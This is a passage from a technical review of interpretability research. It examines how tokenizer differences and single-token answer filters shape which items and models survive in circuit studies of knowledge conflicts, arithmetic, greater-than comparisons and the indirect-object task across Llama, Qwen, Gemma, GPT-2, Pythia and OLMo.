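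There is some reason to expect differences, because the same head can have opposite effects in different prompts. Li and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in Gemma-2b, an earlier and smaller Gemma model, using the World–Capital items. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in short prompts. For two of the four, removal lowered that probability in long prompts. Removing one of these two heads raised the probability by 0.13 in short prompts and lowered it by 0.17 in long ones. The experiment varied the wording but not the relation, so it is only indirect evidence about sport and capitals.

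In their study of whole layers, Li and colleagues measured only the probability of an answer's first token, so they did not need to drop capitals with long names. They did filter for correct answers, keeping only the capitals that the model could name when the prompt contained no false statement.

### Items with a substitute answer

All 532 sport items survived, even though some sports, such as mixed martial arts, have names of several words. ParaConflict lists several accepted names, or aliases, for each true answer, and Pandere and colleagues used the first alias that was a single token. The target for mixed martial arts, for example, became "MMA". If no alias was a single token, they removed the item.

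The single-token requirement therefore changes some of the items that pass it. A model that remembers the athlete's sport may be about to write "mixed", so its logit for "MMA" could be low and L would understate how well it remembers. The alias also changes the paired prompt, which Pandere and colleagues built by replacing the false answer with the chosen name. The model then reads that the athlete "plays the sport of MMA". They do not report how many items have a substitute target. Their measure of behaviour avoids the problem by accepting any name on the list.

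The alias rule works well for comparisons within a family. A base model and its tuned version share a tokenizer, so they receive the same target and the same tokens, and tokenization cannot explain a difference between them. Comparisons between families are less reliable. Gemma's vocabulary is about twice the size of Llama's, so the first single-token alias for Gemma may come earlier in the list, which would give the two models different targets for what looks like the same item.

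The rule also seems to help only with true answers, because Pandere and colleagues describe having no list of alternatives for the false ones. An item about a book by Plato would still fail if the false author were Jane Austen.

### Two defences of the filtered data

Pandere and colleagues acknowledge that sport dominates the surviving sets, but they give two reasons for thinking it does not drive the differences between families.

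They point out that Llama and Qwen were scored on the same 764 items and still received different labels for their edges. This rules out the possibility that the two models differ because they lost different items. The difference itself is fragile, however. The labels come from the top 50 edges, and the gap between the models depends on how far down the list one looks:

| Edges compared | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
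|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Top 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Pandere and colleagues chose the top 50 in advance, so they did not pick the row to suit their results. But they did not test whether the differences between model families are larger than chance would produce.

The bigger weakness is that this defence concerns differences between the families, while the study's main claim is about what all three share. If sport items favour a finding of gating, the study would find gating in all three families. Comparing Llama with Qwen on the same sport-heavy set cannot reveal this bias.

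Their other argument is that the verdict for Gemma is unchanged across its 106 extra items. They give no separate figures for those items, or for Gemma on the 764 it shares with the other models. The extra items are 50 headquarters, 30 capitals and 26 languages, so they add some variety, but they are only 12% of Gemma's surviving set. Adding them would change the averages very little even if different heads handled them. Ranking Gemma's heads on the 106 items alone would be a much better test.

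The published rates are enough to show that the extra items are not responsible for the difference in behaviour. Gemma gave the false answer to about 757 of its 870 items before tuning and 321 after. Even in the worst case, where the base model gave the false answer to all 106 extra items and the tuned model to none, the rate on the shared items would still have fallen from 85% to 42%, slightly more than the fall for Llama or Qwen. A similar calculation for the overlap of heads would need each head's score on each item.

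Neither argument provides evidence about people's names, because none of those 703 items passed the tokenization filter for any model. Tuning could completely rewire the heads that recall authors and founders in all three families without changing any figure in the study.

Pandere and colleagues could have filled part of this gap by using their existing measure of behaviour to check whether tuned models also reject false statements about who wrote a book. According to their appendix, the measure searches up to ten generated tokens for any accepted name, which leaves room for most authors and founders. Their list of limitations contradicts this by describing the measure as restricted to single-token answers. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on all six relations. If the behaviour had changed in the same way for people's names, that would not have shown that the same heads were responsible,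 but finding no change would have been a clear warning against generalizing.

### Why Llama and Qwen keep the same items

Llama and Qwen give the same result for all 2,146 items, even though they come from different companies and their vocabularies differ in size by more than 20,000 entries. The likely reason is that both vocabularies are based on cl100k, the vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

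*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes starting from cl100k and adding common Chinese characters and words, along with words from other languages, to reach about 152,000 tokens. The developers' report on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is less specific. It describes 100,000 tokens from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, plus 28,000 more for other languages, with "no impact on English tokenization".

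Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, identified the source of those 100,000 tokens by examining the tokenizer's ordered list of merges. Llama 3's list begins with the 100,000 merges of the GPT-3.5 tokenizer, then adds 27,744 new ones. They estimate that 48.5% of the text used to learn the new merges was in languages other than English and 30.2% was code.

The models in the conflict study are later releases, but they appear to use the same vocabularies. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 with Llama 3.1's tokenizer and Qwen-2.5 with 151,643 regular tokens, which fits the size Bai and colleagues reported.

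If the Llama and Qwen tokenizers both started from cl100k, that would explain why their surviving sets are identical. A byte-pair tokenizer applies its merges in order, so if the first 100,000 merges join a name into a single token, later merges leave it whole. Names that are single tokens in cl100k should therefore pass the single-token filter for both models. Most names that cl100k splits should fail for both, because the later additions were mainly for other languages and code.

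The finished vocabularies also largely overlap. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) reports that 109,566 of Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens, or 85%, are in Qwen2's vocabulary. Among the Llama tokens that occurred in 50 sample prompts, the share rounds to 100%.

Gemma's vocabulary has a separate origin and, according to Hayase and colleagues, is a subset of the one Google made for its Gemini models. *Qtok* (2024) grouped 13 tokenizers by the similarity of their vocabularies, with Llama 3 and Qwen in one group and Gemma in another.

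Yet Gemma keeps all 764 items that pass for Llama and Qwen, so shared ancestry cannot be the main reason these items pass. Words such as "tennis" and "French" are so common that most large English-heavy vocabularies probably include them. The common ancestor explains only why exactly the same items pass for Llama and Qwen. Running the GPT-4 tokenizer on the 2,146 items would test this explanation. If it is right, that tokenizer should keep the same 764 items, or very nearly.

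Llama and Qwen are therefore less independent as replications than they appear, but only because they were tested on the same items. Meta and Alibaba trained their models separately, so finding gating in both is evidence that it is not a quirk of one model. It is not evidence that gating holds for other facts. Gemma adds little on that point, since 88% of its items are the same 764.

Adding a fourth family would not necessarily widen that set. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) notes that the vocabulary of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also based on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so OLMo 2 would probably keep the same items. Pythia would be more independent because its tokenizer comes from GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. But Pythia's vocabulary is only about half as large, so it might keep fewer items, and there is little reason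 to think it would recover people's full names.

The two tokenizers have a common ancestor but handle numbers differently, because Bai and colleagues made Qwen's split them into single digits. A comparison of Llama and Qwen can use all 764 of these facts, but no addition problem that needs a two-digit answer in one token.

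## Arithmetic: when tokenization removes a whole model

If a model's tokenizer splits every number into digits, no two-digit answer is a single token. That leaves only sums below ten, which hardly test addition. Researchers who need single-token answers therefore tend to drop the model from the task, whereas with country names they can drop only the names that are split and test the model on the rest.

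### One sum under two tokenizers

Llama 3's tokenizer encodes numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. It splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module for Llama 3.1 8B. The number 1732 becomes 173 and 2, while 173200 becomes 173 and 200, so the value of the token 173 depends on how many digits follow it. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 use a separate token for each digit.

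MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". Its paired counterfactual replaces the numbers with 42 and 29, which sum to 71.

| | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the two numbers | 27, 64 | 2, 7, 6, 4 |
| First token of the answer | 91 | 9 |
| Second token of the answer | none | 1 |
| Logit difference at the end of the prompt | "91" minus "71" | "9" minus "7" |

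Llama must compute the whole sum by the end of the prompt, because its next token contains both digits. Gemma and Qwen output only the 9 at that point. To output 9 rather than 8, they must already have computed that 7 plus 4 passes ten, but they can compute the final 1 after the 9.

For these two models, the place value of the first answer token also varies between items. Another counterfactual in the benchmark changes 27 to 47, which makes the answer 111, so at the end of that prompt the models have to predict the hundreds digit.

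### One model left in the benchmark

The circuit part of MIB reports arithmetic results only for Llama-3.1, and a footnote gives the reason for leaving out Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues still measured how well all four of their models add and subtract. For Gemma and Qwen, they let the model generate as many tokens as the answer has digits and checked the result, so tokenization did not prevent them from testing behaviour.

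| Model | Two-digit answer | Addition correct | Subtraction correct | Arithmetic circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | one token | 96% | 88% | yes |
| GPT-2 small | one token | 0% | 10% | no |
| Gemma-2 2B | two tokens | 65% | 43% | no |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | two tokens | 37% | 29% | no |

GPT-2 meets the single-token requirement but cannot add. Gemma and Qwen fail the requirement, but their low accuracy on the task may have been enough to exclude them anyway. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, both Mueller and colleagues and the competition focused on combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Neither Gemma nor Qwen reaches 75% on either operation.

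The accuracy problem goes away with larger models. Gemma 2 9B correctly answers 98.5% of a set of three-digit additions, though these are easier because they involve no carrying. It still splits every number into digits, so the benchmark's rules would exclude it however well it could add.

For Llama, the circuits found by the best methods closely match the full model's behaviour. Their distance from it, averaged over circuit sizes, is 0.00, against 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. But Llama is the only model in the column, so this result compares methods for finding circuits and provides no evidence about whether other models add in the same way. The column still contains only Llama in the competition results that Arad and colleagues published.

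The requirement for single-token answers also limited the dataset for every model. Mueller and colleagues kept only subtractions with positive results, because a minus sign would add a token. This is probably the main reason the subtraction set is only a little over half the size of the addition set. It also means that Llama's subtraction circuit is specifically for subtracting a smaller number from a larger one.

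Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also ended up with arithmetic results only for Llama-3.1-8B. They tested whether one task can involve several mechanisms, using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and they required both the numbers and the results in their addition problems to be single tokens. That requirement is enough to exclude Qwen. They also limited each model to tasks it does reasonably well, which would rule out GPT-2. Only five of their 136 comparisons between task variants involve arithmetic, so they have little evidence about it even for Llama.

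### The search for a carry

Another part of MIB does include Gemma. Its aim is to find where a model stores a particular intermediate value. For addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry, the 1 that passes from the units column to the tens.

They run the model on a sum such as 17 + 25, where the units digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1. They then replace part of an internal activation with its value from 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If that part holds only the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

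The methods differ in which part of the activation they swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a small set of directions in the activation so that swapping them has the predicted effect. Other methods select from existing units: single neurons, principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary), or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that breaks activations into many parts). The simplest method swaps the whole activation.

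| What the method swaps | Gemma-2: average (best layer) | Llama-3.1: average (best layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directions (DAS) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as at chance and the Llama results as showing only faint signs of success. In half of the test pairs, the second sum is random, so the carry differs in about half of those. In the other half of the pairs, the carry always differs. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 25, and Gemma's average of 31 is not far above that.

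They think the gap between the models is probably due to tokenization. Something about arithmetic causes it, since the methods do not work badly on Gemma in general. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter in both models, DAS averaged 95 for Gemma and 94 for Llama when locating the answer, and 77 for both when locating its position in the list. Tokenization could lower Gemma's arithmetic score in two ways. Gemma might add by a different mechanism because it reads and writes digits one at a time, or it might use a carry that the experiment failed to reach.

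The search covered two positions, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. The last token of the second number is the whole number in Llama but only the units digit in Gemma. The difference between the models matters more at the last token of the prompt. For example, 57 + 66 = 123 would become 113 without the carry. Llama predicts the whole answer at that position, so a successful swap can change it directly. Gemma's first answer token is "1" with or without the carry, and the digit that should change comes one token later, outside the search. The swap could still affect that digit, because later tokens draw on earlier ones, but Gemma could also recompute the carry from the original digits. This case is not rare, because about half of all sums of two numbers below 100 reach 100.

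Scoring the sums below 100 separately would help explain Gemma's low score. If Gemma did much better on them, the low score would mostly reflect where the experiment took its measurements. If its score stayed near 25, a different mechanism would be more likely, although the models also differ in size and ability. The correct-answer filter may matter too. If a model's errors on the two sums in a pair are independent, Gemma keeps about 42% of its pairs and Llama about 92%. Sums with a carry matter most here and are probably harder, so Gemma may have lost more of them.

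Llama's higher score is not good evidence of a carry either. One pair designed to change the carry is 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the first sum should give 82, which is also the answer to the second, so a swap that only copied the tens digit of the second answer would pass. Mueller and colleagues suspect this happened, because they report "a total failure" for Llama too on random pairs, where copying does not help. The 23-point gap may therefore have little to do with carrying in either model.

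### Addition with both kinds of token

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models handle the units, tens and hundreds separately, even when their tokenizers do not. It used the same sums for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which hold each three-digit number in one token, and for Gemma 2 9B, which splits it.

They started with 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions and looked for neurons whose activity depended on one column of digits. For example, a neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may be involved in adding 7 and 1 in the units column. They scored every neuron in the relevant layers this way and grouped the high-scoring neurons by column.

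Next they tested the groups by swapping activations between sums. For example, swapping the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the model's answer to 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773. The table shows how often each model's answer changed to exactly the intended number, over 200 pairs of additions per model.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
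|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

A random change would almost never produce the intended number, so the groups clearly do something specific to their column. But they are not clean components. About 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of the groups. Swapping the units group in that model lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. Of those, 31 went to the intended answer and about 30 went to numbers that no combination of digits from the two answers would give. Baeumel and colleagues also tried seven cut-offs for group membership and reported the best result for each group, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

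Baeumel and colleagues conclude that digit circuits exist whether a model encodes numbers whole or digit by digit. This is a real finding for Llama and OLMo, because nothing in their tokenizers forces them to treat 347 as three digits. It is weaker evidence of a common mechanism for Gemma, which has to produce digits one at a time and so should be expected to separate them to some extent. The paper focuses on the other models for this reason. Models that process digits separately can also use quite different circuits to do so, since Llama needs all three digits at the end of the prompt, while Gemma can work on the tens and units later.

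Baeumel and colleagues could include both kinds of model partly because they chose the sums carefully. Every number has three digits, so prompts line up under either tokenizer. Every result is below 1,000, so it is a single token in Llama and OLMo. Only about 40% of pairs of three-digit numbers have a sum that small, and the main experiments also exclude any sum with a carry, which leaves about 13% of all pairs. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, they report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. But the sums they left out of the Gemma comparison are the ones Mueller and colleagues had trouble with, so neither study's results answer the other's questions.

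### Years that GPT-2 splits in two

The greater-than task, by contrast, needs numbers that the tokenizer splits. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so the token after the final 17 can be any two-digit ending, and a sensible one is above 32. They measured the total probability of the endings above 32 minus the total for the rest. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, and the circuit they found kept 89.5% of that performance.

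GPT-2's tokenizer encodes 1700 and most years of the twentieth century as single tokens, so "17" followed by "00" never occurs in the model's ordinary input. Hanna and colleagues therefore removed the single-token years, along with the highest and lowest usable year of each century as starting points, which left 768 of the 900 years from 1000 to 1899. This filter removes round numbers and recent dates, the years that appear most often in GPT-2's training data, whereas the single-token requirement used elsewhere in this field removes rare strings.

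Splitting years this way also makes the counterfactual easy to build. Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01, which changes one token and keeps the length the same. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) reused the sentences and explained that the years must split into two pairs of digits for this reason. They regard such rules as conveniences and note that earlier researchers found the same circuits with different templates. This suggests that the circuits don't depend on the template's wording, but a different tokenizer changes the task itself.

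| Tokenizer | Tokens for 1732 | What can follow "to the year 17" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17, 32 | a two-digit ending |
| Llama-3.1 | 173, 2 | no ending that occurs in ordinary text, since 1745 is 174, 5 |
| Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 1, 7, 3, 2 | one digit, where "3" could begin 1731 or 1739 |

Hanna and colleagues required each answer to be tokenized as it would be in ordinary text. That rule would exclude all 768 years for Llama. Gemma and Qwen could continue the sentence, but their next token would test only the comparison of tens digits, and if the first year were 1732, "3" would be neither right nor wrong. A sentence ending "from the year 1732 to the year 173" would work for all three models, since the next token would be one digit in each. However, it would test the comparison of single digits and would no longer work for GPT-2.

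Software that runs on many models does not remove this problem. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that can load more than two hundred kinds of model, and includes a study of six model families. The library can build and align paired prompts from a user's data, and two of its six main methods need no counterfactual prompts. But anyone who runs the greater-than task across families still has to decide what counts as the answer for each tokenizer. The models do different tasks if the years stay the same, and they get different items if the years change to suit each model.

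### Asking for yes or no

A question with a one-word answer avoids the trouble with numeric answers. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of " Yes" and " No". For the counterfactual, they swapped the two numbers, which keeps the prompt the same length under any tokenizer that uses a fixed number of tokens for four-digit numbers. They tested four Qwen models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. None had to be dropped because of its tokenizer, and all six got at least 98% of 1,000 random comparisons right.

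They conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two attention heads produce the "greater than" signal, while in Llama and Gemma many components contribute to it. The table gives the effect of patching the two most important heads in each model, as a fraction of the difference between the original and swapped prompts.

| Model | Top head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
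| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Gemma does look different, but Llama's top head stands out from the next one more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The activations before that head are better evidence about Llama. In the Qwen models, true and false comparisons become distinguishable only after the layer with the important heads. In Llama, they are already distinguishable two layers earlier, so its top head probably passes on a signal that other components have produced.

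The tokenizers still differ on the numbers in the question. Bhardia and colleagues report large effects at what they call the first digit of each number, at positions 3 and 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma but 3 and 7 in Llama. We would expect this difference if Llama's tokenizer splits 1923 into 192 and 3. In that case, patching position 3 replaces three digits at once, so the results do not show that Llama is sensitive to the first digit in particular. The comparison is also easier for Llama because the first token of each number almost always decides it, which might be why Llama's signal appears early.

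Tokenization cannot be the whole reason for the difference between families, because Gemma splits numbers as Qwen does, yet its signal also appears well before its top head. The number of tokens seems to matter little within Qwen2.5-3B, where the same two heads ranked highest for numbers of two, four and eight digits. Training is another possible cause, since Llama and Gemma are the only models in the set that Bhardia and colleagues label as instruction-tuned.

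Questions such as "Is 7 > 3?" would separate these explanations better, because a single digit is one token in all six models. If Llama still differed from Qwen, the cause could not be how they split numbers.

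## The indirect-object task across model sizes and families

People's names are easier to use than numbers, because a researcher can choose names that every tokenizer in a comparison keeps as a single token. The best-known experiment with names is the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Since 2022, researchers have run it on models of many sizes and several families. They usually draw the names from a short list, so thousands of test sentences may contain only a hundred different names.

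### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the task and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry out three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has already appeared. Induction heads, which recognize repeated patterns, supply the same information by another route.
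2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The other heads play supporting roles. Backup name movers, for example, take over when the experimenters switch off the main ones. The circuit recovers 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56.

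Wang and colleagues measured that average over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of them. The sentences came from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, so each name was the correct answer about a thousand times. Every name, place and object was a single token.

The logit difference needs one logit per name, but Wang and colleagues justify this rule by the need to align token positions across sentences. To switch off a head, they replaced its output at each position with its average output at that position across sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. That average is meaningful only if a position has the same role in every sentence. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the final "to" is the fifteenth token. If the tokenizer split "John", which appears twice, into two tokens,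 the final "to" would be the seventeenth token and the fifteenth would be "a". Averaging over both kinds of sentence would mix the head's output at the final "to" with its output at "a".

### One tokenizer for every size of Pythia

Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium. As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

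Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared sizes much more fully in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They measured performance in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same text and released 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training.

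Name-mover heads appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models learned the task. Individual heads later changed roles. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. To test whether the overall algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the circuit. The scores stayed fairly steady through training and were also high in the larger models. Name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a repeated name, accounted for over 70% of the effect at the final step.

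The circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did, and larger models generally had larger circuits. Copy-suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

All the Pythia models share a tokenizer, so they receive the same tokens in the same positions. Tokenization therefore cannot explain why the smallest circuit lacks duplicate-token heads. Being able to rule out tokenization is the main advantage of comparing sizes within a family.

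Agreement between model sizes provides no evidence about names that the tokenizer splits, because the single-token requirement excludes them at every size and snapshot. If small models performed poorly on split names and larger ones had learned a separate mechanism for them, the experiment would miss the difference and still show a consistent circuit.

The range of names was narrow. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences from Wang and colleagues' generator, so at most 70 different names could be the correct answer. They report that larger datasets did not give much better results, but more sentences from the same generator would draw on the same list of names. That list was built for GPT-2's tokenizer, and they do not mention checking it against Pythia's in their description of the dataset. Common English names are probably single tokens in both, and a few lines of code would be enough to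 check.

### What a correct-answer filter removes

Even when models share a tokenizer, a filter that keeps only correctly answered items can remove different items at different model sizes. Tigges and colleagues left the 70-million-parameter model out of their analysis of the algorithm because it never learned the task. The other sizes performed similarly by the end of training, so a filter would probably affect them more similarly then than at early snapshots, when only some had learned the task.

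Such a filter can also change which words are in the test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences that used eight objects, and it got 239 right. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Keeping only the correct answers would cut "the keys" from 15% of the sentences to about 1%. The paper took its objects from Wang and colleagues' lists of single-token words, so a tokenization filter would have kept all eight, even though the model failed far more often on "the keys" than on the rest.

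Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the test with five random sets of sentences, and GPT-2 failed on "the keys" at least 75% of the time in each. They counted any word other than the right name as a failure, so GPT-2 may often have been starting a phrase such as "to the" instead of choosing the wrong person. A larger model might not have this trouble, in which case two sizes with identical tokens could be tested on different objects.

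### Different heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Tigges and colleagues point out that they studied only one model family. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about one billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are conventional models, and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters in total.

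Xu selected heads by what they attend to. For example, at the end of the prompt, a name-mover head had to attend more to the right name than to the subject, and a previous-token head had to attend mainly to the token just before its own. Xu then replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages and counted how often the right name was still the model's top choice. The table gives the change in this rate, in percentage points, over 500 prompts. Where Xu ran ten controls with random heads from the same layers, their average change is in brackets.

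| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover (top five) | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition (top five) | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Xu concludes that Pythia relies mainly on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name movers.

The Pythia 1B result seems to conflict with the work of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers matter in both smaller and larger Pythia models. The two studies used the same tokenizer, so the discrepancy most likely comes from their methods. Tigges and colleagues kept a head only if removing it reduced the logit difference, while Xu chose heads by their attention alone. The name movers in Pythia 1B still have some effect. When Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference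 fell from 4.00 to −0.47, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

The choice of measure also matters, especially for OLMoE. Removing its S-inhibition heads barely changed how often the model ranked the right name first, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Most circuit studies use logit difference, and by that measure these heads look important in OLMoE as well.

The same choice would decide what a correct-answer filter removes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Xu reports for the 500 prompts.

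| Model | Lost if the right name must be the top token | Lost if it only has to beat the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 48 | 1 |
| OLMo 1B | 61 | 0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 207 | 2 |

OLMoE ranks the recipient's name above the other name about as often as the other models do, but it often ranks a function word or punctuation mark above both. The stricter filter would remove over 40% of its prompts for that reason.

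### Whether tokenization could explain the difference

Xu controlled for tokenization by using prompts in which every word is a single token in all three models. The prompts use 42 names, six places and six objects. All three models therefore receive the same sentences with the words in the same positions, so split names and misaligned prompts cannot account for the different heads.

The tokenizers are also more similar than Xu's list of three separate families suggests. *OLMo* (Groeneveld et al., 2024) describes its model's tokenizer as a modified version of the one from GPT-NeoX, which Pythia uses. OLMoE comes from the same developers as OLMo and appears to use the same tokenizer. Xu's version of the greater-than task is consistent with this, since all three models split years such as 1732 into two pairs of digits and keep years beginning with 19 whole. If the vocabularies are nearly identical,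 a name that passes the filter for one model will almost always pass it for the others. Tokenization is then an even less likely cause, but the comparison also provides little evidence about models with a substantially different tokenizer, such as Gemma.

Random variation in training is a more plausible cause. Xu reports that six training runs of a small model each produced different induction heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) measures, layer by layer, how similar attention heads are after retraining in models of several sizes. Xu had only one trained copy of each of the three larger models, so the results cannot separate differences between families from differences between training runs. The models also differ in training text and architecture.

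Tokenization may have affected a different result in the same paper. Xu reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the task. The model ranked the right name first on only 13% of prompts and preferred it to the wrong name on 57%, which is close to chance. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of very similar sentences. Xu attributes the failure to the model's size, but the earlier result makes that hard to believe.

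The 42 names had to be single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but not for GPT-2. A few split names are unlikely to explain such a large drop, though, because most common names are single tokens in GPT-2 too. A more likely cause is the space after the final "to" in the prompt as Xu prints it. GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word that follows, so a prompt that really ended in a space would be unusual input. This is only a guess, since the larger models would have received the same space. Running GPT-2 with and without it would show whether the space caused the drop.

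### Name lists for several tokenizers

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers more varied tokenizers, those of GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. Every name in its indirect-object sentences is a single token for all four models, so differences between their results cannot come from dropping different names for each model.

Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public data. A circuit that does well on this set has generalized beyond particular names. But the new names must also be single tokens, so the test does not measure whether the circuit would handle a name that the tokenizer splits.

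It is harder to tell how tokenization affects the items in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a way to rank a model's components without counterfactual prompts, by finding patterns that the model's gradients share across several wordings of the same question. It applies this method to GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, using datasets for eleven tasks "available in matched GPT-2 and Pythia variants". The description of the datasets does not define "matched", so the two models might have received identical items, or each might have received items chosen to suit its tokenizer.

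The sentences for the indirect-object task come from the data that Wang and colleagues released, so the names were originally selected for GPT-2. For a task about pronouns, Zhang and colleagues used names associated with men or women, such as Ronald and Amy, and they describe no check on how many tokens each name has. Their software checks that the two prompts in a pair are identical except for the changed word, but this does not guarantee that the tokens line up. For example, one pair replaces "Ashgabat" with "Thimphu", which a tokenizer may split into a different number of pieces.

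The ranking method does not need aligned prompts, but Zhang and colleagues evaluate it by patching activations between the two prompts, and patching does need them to be aligned. In their appendix, they say that paired prompts should have the same length and tokenization. Answers are less of a problem because, when a country's name has several tokens, they score only the first. This keeps "Turkmenistan" in the data but measures only the beginning of the word.

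Zhang and colleagues report that components that contribute to most of the tasks are concentrated in the first three layers of GPT-2 small, but around the tenth and eleventh of Pythia-160M's twelve layers. They also report that the task of naming a famous person's profession resembles the pronoun tasks in GPT-2 but not in Pythia. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, so neither difference comes from their size. Training probably explains much of the difference, but a table of token counts for both tokenizers would show whether they also split the names differently.

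### Which names survive

| Study | Names | Tokenizers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100 English first names | GPT-2 |
| Tigges and colleagues | from Wang and colleagues' generator | no separate check on Pythia described |
| Mueller and colleagues | different names in the public and private data | GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 |
| Xu | 42 | Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE |
| Zhang and colleagues | from Wang and colleagues' data | no separate check on Pythia described |

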